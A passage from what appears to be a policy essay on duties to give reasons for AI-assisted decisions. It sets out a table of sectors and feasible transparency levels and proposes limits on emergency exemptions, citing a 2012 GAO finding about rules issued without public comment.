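| Court judgments, benefits, removing a child | Budgets, but no competitors | Full reasons before the decision takes effect |
| Consumer loans and insurance | Rivals, who need the same licence | Reasons for every refusal, as a condition of the licence |
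| Approving medicines and aircraft | Foreign producers, who need the same approval | Evidence before sale |
| Exporters' hiring and investment | Foreign firms that may owe no reasons | A yearly account to the regulator |
| AI companies' internal research | Rivals at home and abroad, and secrecy | Confidential reports to a regulator |
| Financial trading, cyber defence and weapons | Opponents who act within seconds | Reasons for the rules in advance, and a review afterwards |

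This order is uncomfortable because the bottom rows include many of the decisions that will settle who holds economic and military power. A benefits agency might still explain its decisions in excellent letters long after the companies whose taxes pay for the benefits have stopped explaining theirs. Those companies could then press the government to automate the agency more cheaply too. Full public reasons are unrealistic in the bottom rows, but legislators should therefore insist on at least the confidential reports and later reviews listed there.

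They also need to stop decisions from moving down the table. American agencies must normally invite public comments before they issue a rule, but they can skip this step for "good cause", such as an emergency. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office found that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules over eight years without inviting comments first, usually by citing good cause. A duty to give reasons for AI decisions will also need an exemption for emergencies. To keep institutions from overusing it, each use could expire after 30 days unless the institution gives its reasons by then, and each year a regulator could publish the share of decisions made under the exemption. If that share passed 10% in any sector, the exemption would lapse there until the legislature voted to restore it.
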